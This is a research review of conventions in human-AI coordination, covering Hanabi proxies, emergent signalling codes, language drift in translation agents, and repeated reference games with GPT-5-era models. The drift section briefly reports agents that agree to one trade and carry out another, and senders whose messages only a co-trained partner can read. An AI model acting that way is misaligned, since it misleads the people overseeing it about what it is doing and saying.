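Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat exactly. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), or AH2AC2, therefore gives researchers human proxies for Hanabi, so that all of them can test their agents with the same partners. According to Fukushima and Puphal, the proxies are networks that first learned to imitate the moves in 147,621 human games, and then improved through self-play with a constraint that kept their play from drifting too far from the human records. AH2AC2 also has a contest in predicting people's moves.

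Imitation alone can produce very poor players. When Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on human play from 1,700 games, it scored zero in every game it played with a copy of itself. A clone learns what people do in situations that people reach, but its mistakes can soon lead to situations that the records don't cover. The AH2AC2 proxies average 23.80 with copies of themselves, so they largely avoid this problem.

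Chirra and colleagues paired several kinds of trained agents with these proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a program from the Hanabi community that follows its published conventions. In all the scores below, a lost game counts as zero.

| Training method | With other runs | With AH2AC2 proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, weak entropy bonus | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play, strong entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
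| Off-belief learning, four levels | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, six levels, newer version | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

The agents with the strong entropy bonus agreed almost perfectly across runs but scored less than half as much with the proxies. Their scores with the proxies hardly varied from run to run, which suggests the agents in every run had learned much the same unsuitable conventions. Training that removes arbitrary differences between runs does not steer agents toward the conventions people use.

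The four-level off-belief agents did best with the proxies, which fits the high ratings people gave off-belief agents. The six-level agents used a different learning algorithm, so their lower score doesn't show that extra levels are harmful. All four methods did very badly with Will-Hanabi, so a good score with the proxies doesn't guarantee that an agent can follow the conventions that people in this community teach one another.

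Proxies may also not closely resemble people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* acknowledges that its proxies still need validation in games between people and agents. For Overcooked, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how people and their clones divided the cooking and delivery. The clones did not cover the full range of human behaviour, so tests with them could miss partners that an agent would meet in practice.

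### The convention gap

Scores alone do not show which conventions partners used, so Fukushima and Puphal look at individual Hanabi plays. Their measure predicts failures from the visible cards and the literal meaning of the hints. The convention gap is

the average predicted chance of failure − the actual failure rate.

Suppose the green stack has reached 2 and a player knows only that a certain card is green. If no other green cards are in view, the card could be any of two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Only a 3 can go on the stack, so based on the colour alone, playing the card has a 6/8, or 75%, chance of failing. If the partners use colour hints only for playable cards, playing it will almost never fail.

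The gap is an average over many plays. In Fukushima and Puphal's illustration, five plays have predicted failure rates of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, which average 40%. If one of the five fails, the actual rate is 20% and the gap is 20 percentage points. When hints have fully identified a card, playing it adds nothing to the gap, because the literal prediction is already certain.

They applied this to 9,017 plays from 425 public two-player games on the website hanab.live. The gap for people was +26.16 points. For off-belief agents it rose with each level, from +1.57 at the first, which learns to read hints literally, to +21.68 at the fifth. The fifth-level agents averaged 24.16 points per game and the people 18.52, so the gap does not measure skill.

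The next table shows how often people and fifth-level agents made each kind of play, with the gap for those plays in brackets. The last two rows overlap with those above.

| Card played | People | Fifth-level agents |
|---|---|---|
| Partner has just hinted its colour | 29.0% (+40.9) | 40.4% (+40.3) |
| Partner has just hinted its rank | 24.5% (+20.1) | 24.3% (+11.9) |
| Partner hinted it earlier | 41.1% (+16.8) | 33.7% (+6.4) |
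| Newest card, never hinted | 2.9% (+48.8) | 0.8% (+23.5) |
| Older card, never hinted | 2.5% (+43.2) | 0.7% (+18.3) |
| Partner has just hinted a different card by colour | 2.6% (+61.3) | 0.3% (+13.7) |
| Partner has just hinted a different card by rank | 1.3% (+41.1) | 0.2% (+10.3) |

People and agents respond almost identically to a new colour hint, which both treat as a sign that the card is playable. They differ most when a hint about one card leads the player to play another. In 193 cases, people played a card that had never received a hint right after a colour hint about a different card. The chance of failure was 69.6% based only on the literal content of the hints, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. The pattern matches the finesse, a move that this community teaches. One player hints at a card and the other, by agreement, plays a different one, chosen by its place in the hand.

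Agents trained with off-belief learning may be unable to give such a hint. First-level agents interpret past hints as if their partner had chosen them at random, and agents at each later level interpret hints as if an agent from the level below had given them. A hint about one card therefore gives them little information about which other card to play.

Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the human advantage is concentrated in these indirect hints. This is true per play, but such plays are rare, and multiplying their frequency by their gap gives about 2.2 of the 26.16 points. Cards hinted earlier explain more of the difference in total scores, contributing about 6.9 points for people and 2.2 for the fifth-level agents. The gap on indirect hints is better evidence that people use a different kind of convention than that they have a large overall advantage.

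Players who have been taught conventions are also an unusual group. Even pairs who had played only one game together in the sample had a gap of 22.1 points. They probably knew the same system before they met, though some may have played together outside the sample. A second set of 1,858 games, from the public part of AH2AC2, had a similar gap of 27.62 points, but those games came from the same website and community. Neither set shows how people without taught conventions would play.

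Fukushima and Puphal's mixed pairs suggest how large a gap could arise just because a partner tends to hint at playable cards. When a fifth-level agent played with a first-level one, the fifth-level agent's plays still had a gap of 9.0 points. The human gap is much larger, but some of it may have the same cause. Partners in the mixed pairs also misunderstood each other. The fifth-level agent kept treating colour hints as instructions to play, and its failure rate after such hints rose from 0.8% with a copy of itself to 13.3% with the first-level agent.

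### Do clones learn the rarer conventions?

Fukushima and Puphal trained their clone of human play on AH2AC2's public games and measured its convention gap when it played with a fifth-level agent. The clone had learned the common response to colour hints. But when its partner had just hinted a different card by colour, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training games contained too few examples of the rare conventions for the clone to learn them.

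The choice of partner weakens this conclusion. A fifth-level agent almost never uses an indirect hint to mean "play your other card", so even a clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would misread the agent's hints. A clone of fifth-level play did not have this problem with the same partner, but it had learned that partner's conventions. Testing the human clone with a partner that uses the finesse would show whether the problem comes from the clone or from the mismatch in conventions.

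The result also doesn't apply directly to the AH2AC2 proxies, which learned from almost 90 times as many games and then improved through self-play. Clones of fifth-level play imitated it more closely when trained on more data, so the proxies may have kept some of the rare conventions. If they didn't, agents could do well with the proxies without learning to understand a finesse.

### Blocking a convention

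Fukushima and Puphal used fifth-level agents to test what would happen if players lost a convention, which records of past games cannot show. Whenever an agent was about to play a card whose colour its partner had just hinted, the program removed that option and the agent took its next choice. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07.

Many of the blocked plays happened a turn later instead. Plays of cards hinted earlier rose from 34% of the total to 66%, and the gap for these plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points, so the hint had kept its meaning. When the researchers prevented agents from ever playing a card known only by its colour hints, the score fell by 5.77 points and the overall gap shrank to 3.5 points.

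They then sorted plays into narrower situations and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking any play disrupts the game, so they compared each block with random blocks that occurred equally often. Blocking the largest situation lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking. Blocking the eight situations separately lowered it by 0.77 points in total, and blocking them all at once lowered it by 1.84. This suggests that the agents could usually act on a hint in another way until the researchers blocked several ways at once, so a convention can contribute a lot to the gap and still be easy to do without.

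This rerouting differs from renegotiating a convention. The pairs who began calling "the wrench" a leg changed how they referred to it, and each partner had to follow the change. The Hanabi agents' networks did not change, and an agent that remembered a hint could act on it later without any new understanding with its partner. Agents that could retrain under the block might find better substitutes, so the measured losses are upper limits on what they would lose after adapting.

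## Simulations in which agents invent their own signals

In simulations of emergent communication, researchers connect two neural networks by a channel of initially meaningless symbols and reward both networks when they communicate successfully. Any meaning the symbols acquire is therefore a convention between the networks. A Hanabi hint, by contrast, gives a player true information even if the partners share no conventions.

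The usual set-up is a larger version of the signalling game. A sender network receives an object, such as an image or a list of properties, and emits one symbol or a string of them. A receiver network uses the message to pick the object from several candidates or reconstruct its properties. At first the sender emits symbols roughly at random and the receiver guesses. Training makes successful messages more likely and the receiver's answers more accurate, until the pair has a working code.

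The code that agents invent together is often useless to other partners. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports ten training runs in which messages raised a pair's success rate by 0.288 on average. When a sender from one run was paired with a receiver from another, messages raised the success rate by only 0.001 on average across the 90 combinations, and lowered it in 51 of them.

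### Two parts of the training loss

A message can fail because the sender uses it for several objects, or because the receiver misreads a perfectly clear message. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, separate the two causes mathematically. In their main game the receiver responds to a message m by giving every object x a probability ρ(x | m). Both networks try to minimise

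L = the average of −log ρ(x | m),

where x is the object the sender saw. Let p(x) be the chance that object x comes up and π(m | x) the chance that the sender then uses message m. The best possible receiver for this sender follows Bayes' rule:

ρ*(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) / (the sum of p(y) π(m | y) over all objects y).

Since −log ρ equals −log ρ* + log(ρ*/ρ), averaging the two terms separately gives

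L = H(X | M) + the average over messages of D(ρ* ‖ ρ).

H(X | M) is the information loss, the uncertainty about the object that remains even for the best receiver. It depends only on the sender and is zero if no two objects share a message. The other term is the co-adaptation loss, in which D measures how far the actual receiver's probabilities are from the best receiver's. D is zero if they are the same.

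In the following invented example, the object is a cat or a dog with equal probability.

| Sender | Receiver | Information loss | Co-adaptation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ka" for cat, "mo" for dog | Training partner, gives the right animal a 90% probability | 0 | 0.11 |
| "ka" for cat, "mo" for dog | Stranger with the opposite code, gives the right animal 10% | 0 | 2.30 |
| "ka" for both | Gives each animal 50% | 0.69 | 0 |

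The sender's messages are as clear as they could be, so the unfamiliar receiver's errors come entirely from the co-adaptation loss, which measures how far the receiver's interpretation is from the best possible reading of those messages. Skyrms makes the same point about mismatched signalling systems.

Rita and colleagues then tested both parts of the loss on objects the networks had not seen. Each object had six properties with ten possible values each, which made a million possible objects, and the networks trained on 4,000 of them. The information loss soon fell almost to zero for both familiar and unfamiliar objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling for familiar objects but rose for unfamiliar ones, so the receiver was overfitting. It had learned the messages for the training objects without learning a rule that covered the rest.

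A receiver that can memorise thousands of unrelated messages also damages the code itself, because training then puts little pressure on the sender to build messages from reusable parts, such as one symbol for each colour. To measure the damage, the researchers froze the sender and taught its code to a new receiver, using only the training objects. The new receiver recovered 58% of the properties of unfamiliar objects.

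The remedy was to replace the receiver after every update to the sender, and to train each replacement only until it stopped improving on a separate set of objects. A new receiver that learned the resulting code recovered 95% of the properties. The correlation between how similar objects were and how similar their messages were also rose from 0.22 to 0.39. Constant retraining takes a lot of computation, but two ordinary adjustments to the receiver network achieved 87%. With photographs of celebrities and only a hundredth of the usual training images, the early-stopping method raised the score from 0.39 to 0.69.

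Having to adapt to a learner seems to help a sender, as long as the learner has not memorised everything. When the researchers removed the co-adaptation part of the loss from the sender's training, success with unfamiliar objects fell by about 15 points.

The new receivers were trained on the code before the test, so they resemble newcomers to a group more than strangers. Two senders could both have structured codes and still use different symbols for red. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) also found that new learners pick up structured codes more easily, even if their networks have a different design, but it found no link between structure and success with new objects. Rita and colleagues did find a strong link when they varied how far the receiver trained, and they suggest that standard training covers too narrow a range to reveal it. They found no such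 link in their games with images.

### Signals that strangers can work out

For agents to understand unfamiliar partners without being taught their signals, something outside the code must favour one assignment of signals to meanings over the others. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) proposed that two features of the physical world together do this: some signals take more energy than others, and some meanings come up more often.

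Suppose one meaning comes up 44% of the time and another 22%, and one signal takes 1 unit of energy while the other takes 2. Using the lower-energy signal for the more common meaning takes 0.44 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 = 0.88 units on average, while the reverse takes 0.44 × 2 + 0.22 × 1 = 1.10, so every designer should arrive at the first code. If the signals take equal energy, or the meanings are equally common, the two codes tie and strangers have to guess between them.

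Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, tested both conditions in a game with five meanings. The table shows how much probability, on average, separately trained partners assigned to the right meaning.

| | Equally common meanings | Unequally common meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Free signals | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Costly signals | 0.20 | 0.93 |
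| Always guessing the commonest meaning | 0.20 | 0.44 |

These agents had 17 signals. One was the cheapest, and the other 16 formed four groups of four with equal costs. Agents trained by self-play scored 0.95 with their own partners but only 0.24 with strangers, because each pair had chosen different signals from within the groups. Other-play solves this if the designer tells it which signals are interchangeable. The 2021 method, called QED, discovers them:

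1. It trains a batch of pairs independently.
2. For every two pairs, it searches for a renaming of signals that makes one pair's behaviour match the other's, and keeps the renaming if the match is close.
3. It trains a new batch by other-play, using the renamings found so far.
4. It repeats the process until agents do about as well with strangers as with their own partners.

The final agents treat the signals in a group as synonyms and score 0.93 with both kinds of partner, the same as other-play with the correct list. Bullard and colleagues warn that the search depends on good starting policies, since poor ones could lead it to find false equivalences. Muglich and colleagues later applied a similar idea in Hanabi, using learned symmetries.

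The useful feature is harder to find when signals are more complicated. In the 2020 study, simulated robot arms communicated by gestures, and the researchers trained an outside observer on some senders and tested it on others. With two meanings, an observer given only a gesture's energy use at the test was right at least 97% of the time. An observer trained and tested on the whole movement was right 66–75% of the time, about the same as the 67% it would have scored by always guessing the more common meaning. The whole movement contained the energy code, but the observer did not learn to pick it out from the other details. With ten meanings, even observers given the energy values were right at most 61% of the time.

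### Messages that get longer instead of shorter

People save effort without being told to, as the tangram directors did, and the most common words in a language tend to be short. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) found that networks do the opposite. The sender had to name 1,000 inputs, the most common of which came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. It could use up to 30 symbols per message, including one to mark the end. Nearly all messages were close to that limit, and the most common inputs got the longest messages.

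| Code, with about 40 symbols available | Average length, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Networks with a penalty for length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.40 |

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the long messages to the receiver. Untrained senders produced messages no longer than random typing would. But untrained receivers could already distinguish the long messages of the finished code better than English words, so longer messages made early training easier. Nothing offset this advantage, because extra symbols carried no penalty. When the researchers added a small penalty for each symbol, common inputs got shorter messages, but fewer runs succeeded, and none did with a large penalty.

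Human brevity may depend on the same balance. Chaabouni and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which people also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that later simulations reproduced the human pattern by building in human-like biases towards efficiency.

A length penalty shortens the whole code for every receiver, so it still doesn't reproduce what the tangram pairs did. The directors in those pairs adjusted to each matcher, which a sender can't do without information about who is listening.

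### Larger and changing populations

In one experiment with 150 people, larger groups invented simpler and more consistent languages. Training with many partners should discourage private codes between agents too, but early simulations mostly failed to reproduce the result. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) describes one earlier study with a small but consistent benefit from larger populations, one with slight improvements in a few settings and one with no relationship. In the paper's own simulations, populations of identical networks did not improve with size, and larger ones were somewhat less successful with new objects.

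The researchers suspected that the networks were too much alike, so they gave each one a different learning speed. With that change, increasing the population from 2 to 20 made senders' messages more alike, made the codes about 22% more structured, and reduced variation between runs. Yet the best small population, with fast-learning senders and slow-learning receivers, still beat the large ones. The benefit of size may therefore come largely from including some slow receivers, which reward senders for using a code that is easy to learn.

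A second difference from human groups is that each network in these simulations usually stays either a sender or a receiver throughout. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) argued that simulations lacked two things that shape human languages: limits on memory and alternating roles. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) tested alternating roles. Ten agents met in random pairs and referred to images with single symbols from a vocabulary of 100. In the full method, agents swapped roles, and each receiver also learned to imitate the sender's choice of symbol. The table shows the results for photographs of celebrities after two million interactions.

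| Method | Successful interactions | Chance that two agents use the same symbol for a scene |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles with imitation | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| Swapped roles without imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| Fixed roles | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| Fixed roles with imitation | 86.1% | 18.9% |

With fixed roles, each sender kept its own vocabulary and the receivers learned them all, so successful communication within a group is poor evidence that the group has a shared convention. An agent that will later have to send signals, by contrast, has a reason to adopt the ones it receives. Across all four image collections, agents with fixed roles agreed on a symbol only 2–14% of the time, compared with 82–94% for agents with the full method.

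But fixed roles don't always prevent agreement. The senders in the 2022 populations never acted as receivers, yet their messages were fairly similar to one another. Rita and colleagues suggest that sharing a receiver can be enough to produce agreement if senders learn quickly. The two simulations differ in too many ways to isolate the reason for their different results.

Agents still agreed on signals in larger groups. When Toquebiau and colleagues trained 1,000 agents, they chose the same symbol 92% of the time, although success fell from 99% with ten agents to 96%. A shared code was also easier for newcomers to learn. A newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to understand a population trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 when the pressure to imitate was strongest. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) reports that groups of three agents aligned their signals and recovered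 after a fourth joined. Neither result implies that two populations that developed separately would understand each other, because in both cases the newcomer learned the existing group's code.

Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, tested whether agents from separate populations could understand each other using drawings in place of symbols. The sender sees an image and draws a set of straight lines. The receiver then tries to pick, from ten images, the one that shows a different example of the same kind of thing. Separate populations understood each other better when each was larger. As populations grew, members of the same population drew less alike, but the difference between populations shrank and the drawings looked more like the images. Kim argues that an agent with many partners cannot rely on any one partner's quirks, so it relies on resemblance, which strangers can also see. Giving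 individual networks more capacity did not have the same effect.

The comparison is reasonably fair because training stopped at the same level of success within the group, whatever its size. But all the populations used the same network design, so their agents may have found the same features easy to see, and people might not find those features easy to see. Symbols also don't resemble what they stand for, so partners can't use resemblance to work out their meaning. In Caldwell and Smith's small human groups, by contrast, drawings came to look less like what they depicted with use, perhaps because members learned the local code directly from one another.

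### How a borrowed language drifts

Designers can avoid starting from meaningless symbols by training agents on human language first. If they then reward the agents only for completing a task, the agents' language drifts. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) list three forms of drift in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. Grammar can degrade, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Words can change meaning, as when "an old teaching" means an old man. Agents can also do something other than what they say, as when an agent agrees to one trade and carries out another.

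Their main experiment used a translation game. The sender translates a French caption into English, the receiver translates the English into German, and only the German counts towards success in the game. Both agents had first learned from human translations. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. At the start, the pair's German scored 15.7 and the sender's English scored 29.4.

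| Further training | Change in German | Change in English |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver only, sender frozen | +5.3 | None |
| Both, for the German score | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | Roughly none |

With plain reward training, the German improved while the English passed between the two networks deteriorated. The sender repeated words and full stops and produced strings such as "cfighting", and the receiver learned to translate them. This is another case of co-adaptation, but here outsiders can be misled by words they think they know. In a simpler game with a fixed vocabulary, Lu and colleagues found that the receiver identified some properties correctly even though the sender used the wrong words for them.

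Their remedy, seeded iterated learning, repeatedly passes the language to a learner with limited time:

1. Copy the current sender, the "student", to make a "teacher".
2. Train the teacher with a receiver for the task reward, but only briefly.
3. Have the teacher translate a set of captions, and train the student to imitate the results for a limited number of steps.
4. Let the receiver adjust to the new student, and start again.

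The student learns regular improvements more readily than oddities. After most rounds of imitation, a separate language model rated the student's English as more natural than the teacher's. When the researchers stopped the imitation rounds and returned to plain reward training, the English soon deteriorated while the German kept improving. The drift therefore comes from the reward, and earlier rounds of imitation do not prevent it.

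Mixing human translations into the reward training also worked, but it involved a trade-off between the English and German results. With little weight on the human examples, the English drifted. The heaviest weight preserved the English slightly better than seeded iterated learning did, but lowered the German score by 3.6 points. Rare words still went wrong with both methods. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that the mixed method could collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning fitted human text less well. It combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

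Drift differs from the way people revise a name. When people changed "the wrench" to "the leg", a bystander could have followed the change. The translation networks' new usages had no visible explanation and came only from a reward that did not depend on whether anyone else could understand them.

### Codes that language models invent

Recent work replaces the small networks with pretrained language models, which have already learned human words and associations. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes the earliest study of this kind with models that receive no further training. The study used Llama-3-70B in both roles, a form of self-play, so success could reflect associations that a different partner might lack.

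*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, in which pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs all developed artificial vocabularies for a reference game. The mixed pairs' conventions were closer to human ones than the model pairs' conventions were. A human partner may therefore steer an invented code towards forms that other people can learn, much as a slow receiver steers a sender towards a code that is easy to teach.

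## Language models in repeated naming tasks with people and with each other

In most tests of language models, the partners use ordinary English instead of an invented code, so the partner learns something from even the first description. Researchers study how the descriptions change after that. The tangram pairs shortened a description once the partner had understood it and kept the words that worked. A model could do the same, because it usually receives the whole conversation so far with every request.

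Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested this with models that are now old: GPT-4 with vision, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, Claude 3 Opus and two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5. Each game used four similar photographs, and each photograph was the target six times. To test the models as listeners, the researchers replayed the messages from 54 recorded games between people. GPT-4 became more accurate as these messages got shorter, much as human listeners had. The other models improved less, or only in simplified versions of the game.

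As speakers, none of the models became more efficient without being told to. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on and kept introducing new words, while IDEFICS and LLaVA mostly repeated themselves. Hua and Artzi then made the instructions increasingly explicit. When they asked for no more information than the listener needed, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages. When they asked for shorter messages, Gemini also shortened its messages, but all three models still changed their wording from one round to the next. The three behaved like people only after the prompt also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages and to keep a message unchanged once it could not get shorter. Hua and Artzi doubt that prompting is the solution, since these instructions suit only this game.

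### People and GPT-5.2 in all four combinations

In January 2026, Zeng, Li and colleagues reported a fuller test with GPT-5.2 in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. They switched off the model's reasoning so that it would reply quickly. A director saw 12 photographs of baskets in a set order and described them in a text chat. The matcher saw the same 12 baskets mixed with six others and had to put the right ones in the director's order. Both could write as much as they liked. Each of the 89 pairs played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order, and partners kept their roles throughout.

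| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | About 80% | +4.0 points | −75 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | +11* |
| GPT-5.2 and person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | −25* |
| Person and GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points* | −129* |

*This change could be due to chance.

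Human pairs finished above 90% and pairs of models at 77%. The models wrote about 1,400 words in every round, roughly three times as many as people wrote in their first round. In one transcript, a GPT-5.2 director described a picnic basket in as much detail in the fourth round as in the first. The matchers often repeated the whole description back and asked for confirmation, even after several successes with the same basket.

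Pairs with a human director and a model matcher needed the most words and turns. Pairs with a model director lost the most accuracy, partly because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round. In one of these games, a person spent two rounds asking questions to work out which of two similar baskets the model meant. In the third round the model described a different basket, so the person placed the wrong one. A human pair with the same two baskets could refer to "the one we worked hard on last time".

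A director who describes the wrong basket has lost track of the task, which is different from failing to settle on a name. Zeng and colleagues also ran small follow-ups with pairs of models, with at most two runs per setting. Pairs using low, medium and high reasoning finished with accuracies of 92%, 92% and 100%. The researchers point out that accuracy didn't rise steadily, and they see no sign of common ground. But accuracy didn't fall as it had in the main experiment, so switching off reasoning there may have caused some of the decline. This is only a hint, because there were so few runs and a single basket is worth 8.3 percentage points.

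A simpler prompt did not prevent a fall from 100% to 75%, and pairing different models did not help either. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50%, whichever model directed, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 never got above 63%. As in the cross-play results for trained agents, copies of one model did better together than different models did.

The prompts may also have discouraged the models from reusing names. Both players were told that feedback from earlier rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although only the order of the baskets had changed. A model that took this literally had a reason to describe every basket from scratch.

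### GPT-5 with tangrams

A month later, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result for pairs of models in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Their participants, 109 students and GPT-5 with low reasoning, worked with ten tangrams. In each of 50 turns, the director sent one description, the matcher chose a figure, and both saw whether the choice was right. Each tangram was the target once in every block of ten turns.

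| Pair | Accuracy, first block → last | Words per description, first → last | Descriptions that mainly used a comparison, such as "the ice skater" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 | 68% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 | 5% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% → about 70% | Still about 30 at the end | 24% |

The GPT-5 pairs were wrong almost half the time in the first block but reached 86% accuracy in the second. They must have used the record of earlier turns, because if copies of a model understood each other only by describing and seeing things alike, they would have done well from the first block. Their messages did not get shorter as their accuracy rose. Mixed pairs improved too, but their final accuracy was well below the human pairs' starting accuracy.

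Bingham (2026) reports in *TRACE* that a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell had five earlier models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play a six-round tangram game in pairs. The model pairs developed nothing comparable to human conventions, while people improved from 78% to 96%.

The studies by Jones and by Zeng differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Zeng and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
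|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5, low reasoning |
| Targets | 12 baskets, among 18 | 10 tangrams |
| Roles | Fixed | Swapped every turn |
| Conversation | Free chat | One description, then a choice |
| Feedback | After each round of 12 | After every choice |
| Images from earlier rounds | Not shown to the model again | Kept in the model's context |

Members of both teams then looked for the cause together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They used the baskets again but kept the images from all earlier rounds in the models' context. They ran 40 sessions of five rounds each, with pairs of GPT-5.2 or pairs of GPT-5.5. In half the sessions, they prompted the models to write concise but informative messages. In the other half, they told the director to track its earlier descriptions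 and make them as short as possible.

Accuracy stayed high in every condition, so the earlier decline was probably not a general feature of GPT-5.2. A model can't easily check what its old descriptions referred to if it no longer has the pictures. But the researchers had also corrected the program, so the images may not fully explain the difference.

When asked only to be concise, GPT-5.2 pairs used 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710, and both totals fell slightly over time. The explicit prompt cut these totals by 63% and 76%, respectively. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 went from 59 descriptive words per round to 33, or fewer than three per basket, using names such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". By then it was reusing all its words from the previous round, and its accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions, but its accuracy fell to 92.5% in the last round.

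This looks like what the tangram pairs did, except that GPT-5.5 was brief from the first round, before the partners had agreed on anything. It used 59 words for 12 baskets, or about five each. It could start short because its partner was a copy likely to read "rect picnic" the same way. Zeng, Paige and colleagues warn that such early shortening could harm a partner who sees the object differently. They also note that their two prompts differed in output format and conversation rules, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole effect.

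### Why mixed pairs do badly

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to remove the obvious differences between GPT-5 and a human partner by telling the model to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its partners now took it for a person 59% of the time, up from 12%. Messages in mixed pairs were as short as in human pairs. Accuracy was slightly better than with the original prompt but still far below that of human pairs, and the partners reused fewer of each other's words. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did very well, using short and stable names.

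The new prompt also improved how GPT-5 used feedback. With the original prompt, the model was no more likely to reuse its wording after a human matcher succeeded than after the matcher failed. With the new one, it reused successful wording more, as people do, but mixed pairs still lagged. Jones and colleagues therefore suspect that people and GPT-5 see different things in the same figure. For example, the model might not see a skater in the shape a person calls "the ice skater". They conclude that the ability to form conventions belongs to the pair rather than to each member.

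Tests of later models as matchers support this explanation. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) gave eight models descriptions of dogs, baskets and tangrams from 48 successful conversations between people. In some conditions, the models could question a director, played by GPT-5.4, that had the human description. The table shows how many percentage points below people's accuracy three of the models scored at their best.

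| Matcher | Tangrams | All four picture sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 (could be due to chance) | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.5 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9 | 27.3 |

Models did worst when they got no description and had to find the target by asking yes-or-no questions, even though they asked the most questions in that condition. They also tended to be overconfident. Hua and Artzi's finding that a model can follow people's descriptions therefore does not hold for every later model on harder pictures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human matchers had talked to the person describing the figures, while the models received words that someone else had helped to shape, like the overhearers in Schober and Clark's experiment. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to human accuracy.

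Sometimes people do most of the adapting. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, paired 40 people with the older GPT-4.1. The instructor saw a pattern of four pieces and told the builder how to make it from a set of 24. All four puzzles used the same four pieces. Pairs solved more puzzles when the instructor could see the builder's work, but they did not improve from one puzzle to the next. Zeng, Paige and colleagues add that people in this study adopted the model's expressions more often than the reverse. The students in the 1990s who thought they were typing to a database behaved similarly.

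Mixed pairs of people and language models do sometimes communicate reliably, as they did in *Shaping Shared Languages*, a 2025 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues in which pairs developed artificial vocabularies. The artificial vocabularies may have helped because neither partner could fall back on a habitual way of describing things.

### Separating a shared history from a shared vocabulary

Many of these studies count how many words partners reuse and treat reuse as a sign of a pact. But two strangers who describe the same red triangle will both say "red" and "triangle". Wang, Mishra and colleagues designed a control for this overlap in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (June 2026). They compared 42 human pairs from an existing collection of spoken tangram games with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents set to high reasoning. Partners saw a board of 20 coloured pieces, one described a target, and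 they swapped roles after each success.

The researchers then built artificial pairs from the transcripts:

1. They took a round from one real pair, A.
2. They looked for a round from another pair, B, with the same target, at about the same point in the game, and as far as possible with the same number of turns and the same outcome.
3. They combined the two rounds as if one partner came from A and the other from B, and repeated this until they had a whole artificial session.

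Both members of an artificial pair have described the target before, but not with each other. If a pair's shared words come from its own history, they should be common in real pairs and rare in artificial ones. The measure was the chance that a turn contains at least one expression that both partners use, with very common words removed and close variants such as "angular piece" and "angular shape" grouped together.

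| | Odds ratio, real pairs against artificial pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.85 | 6.51 to 7.20 |
| GPT-5 agents | 1.26 | 0.99 to 1.61 |

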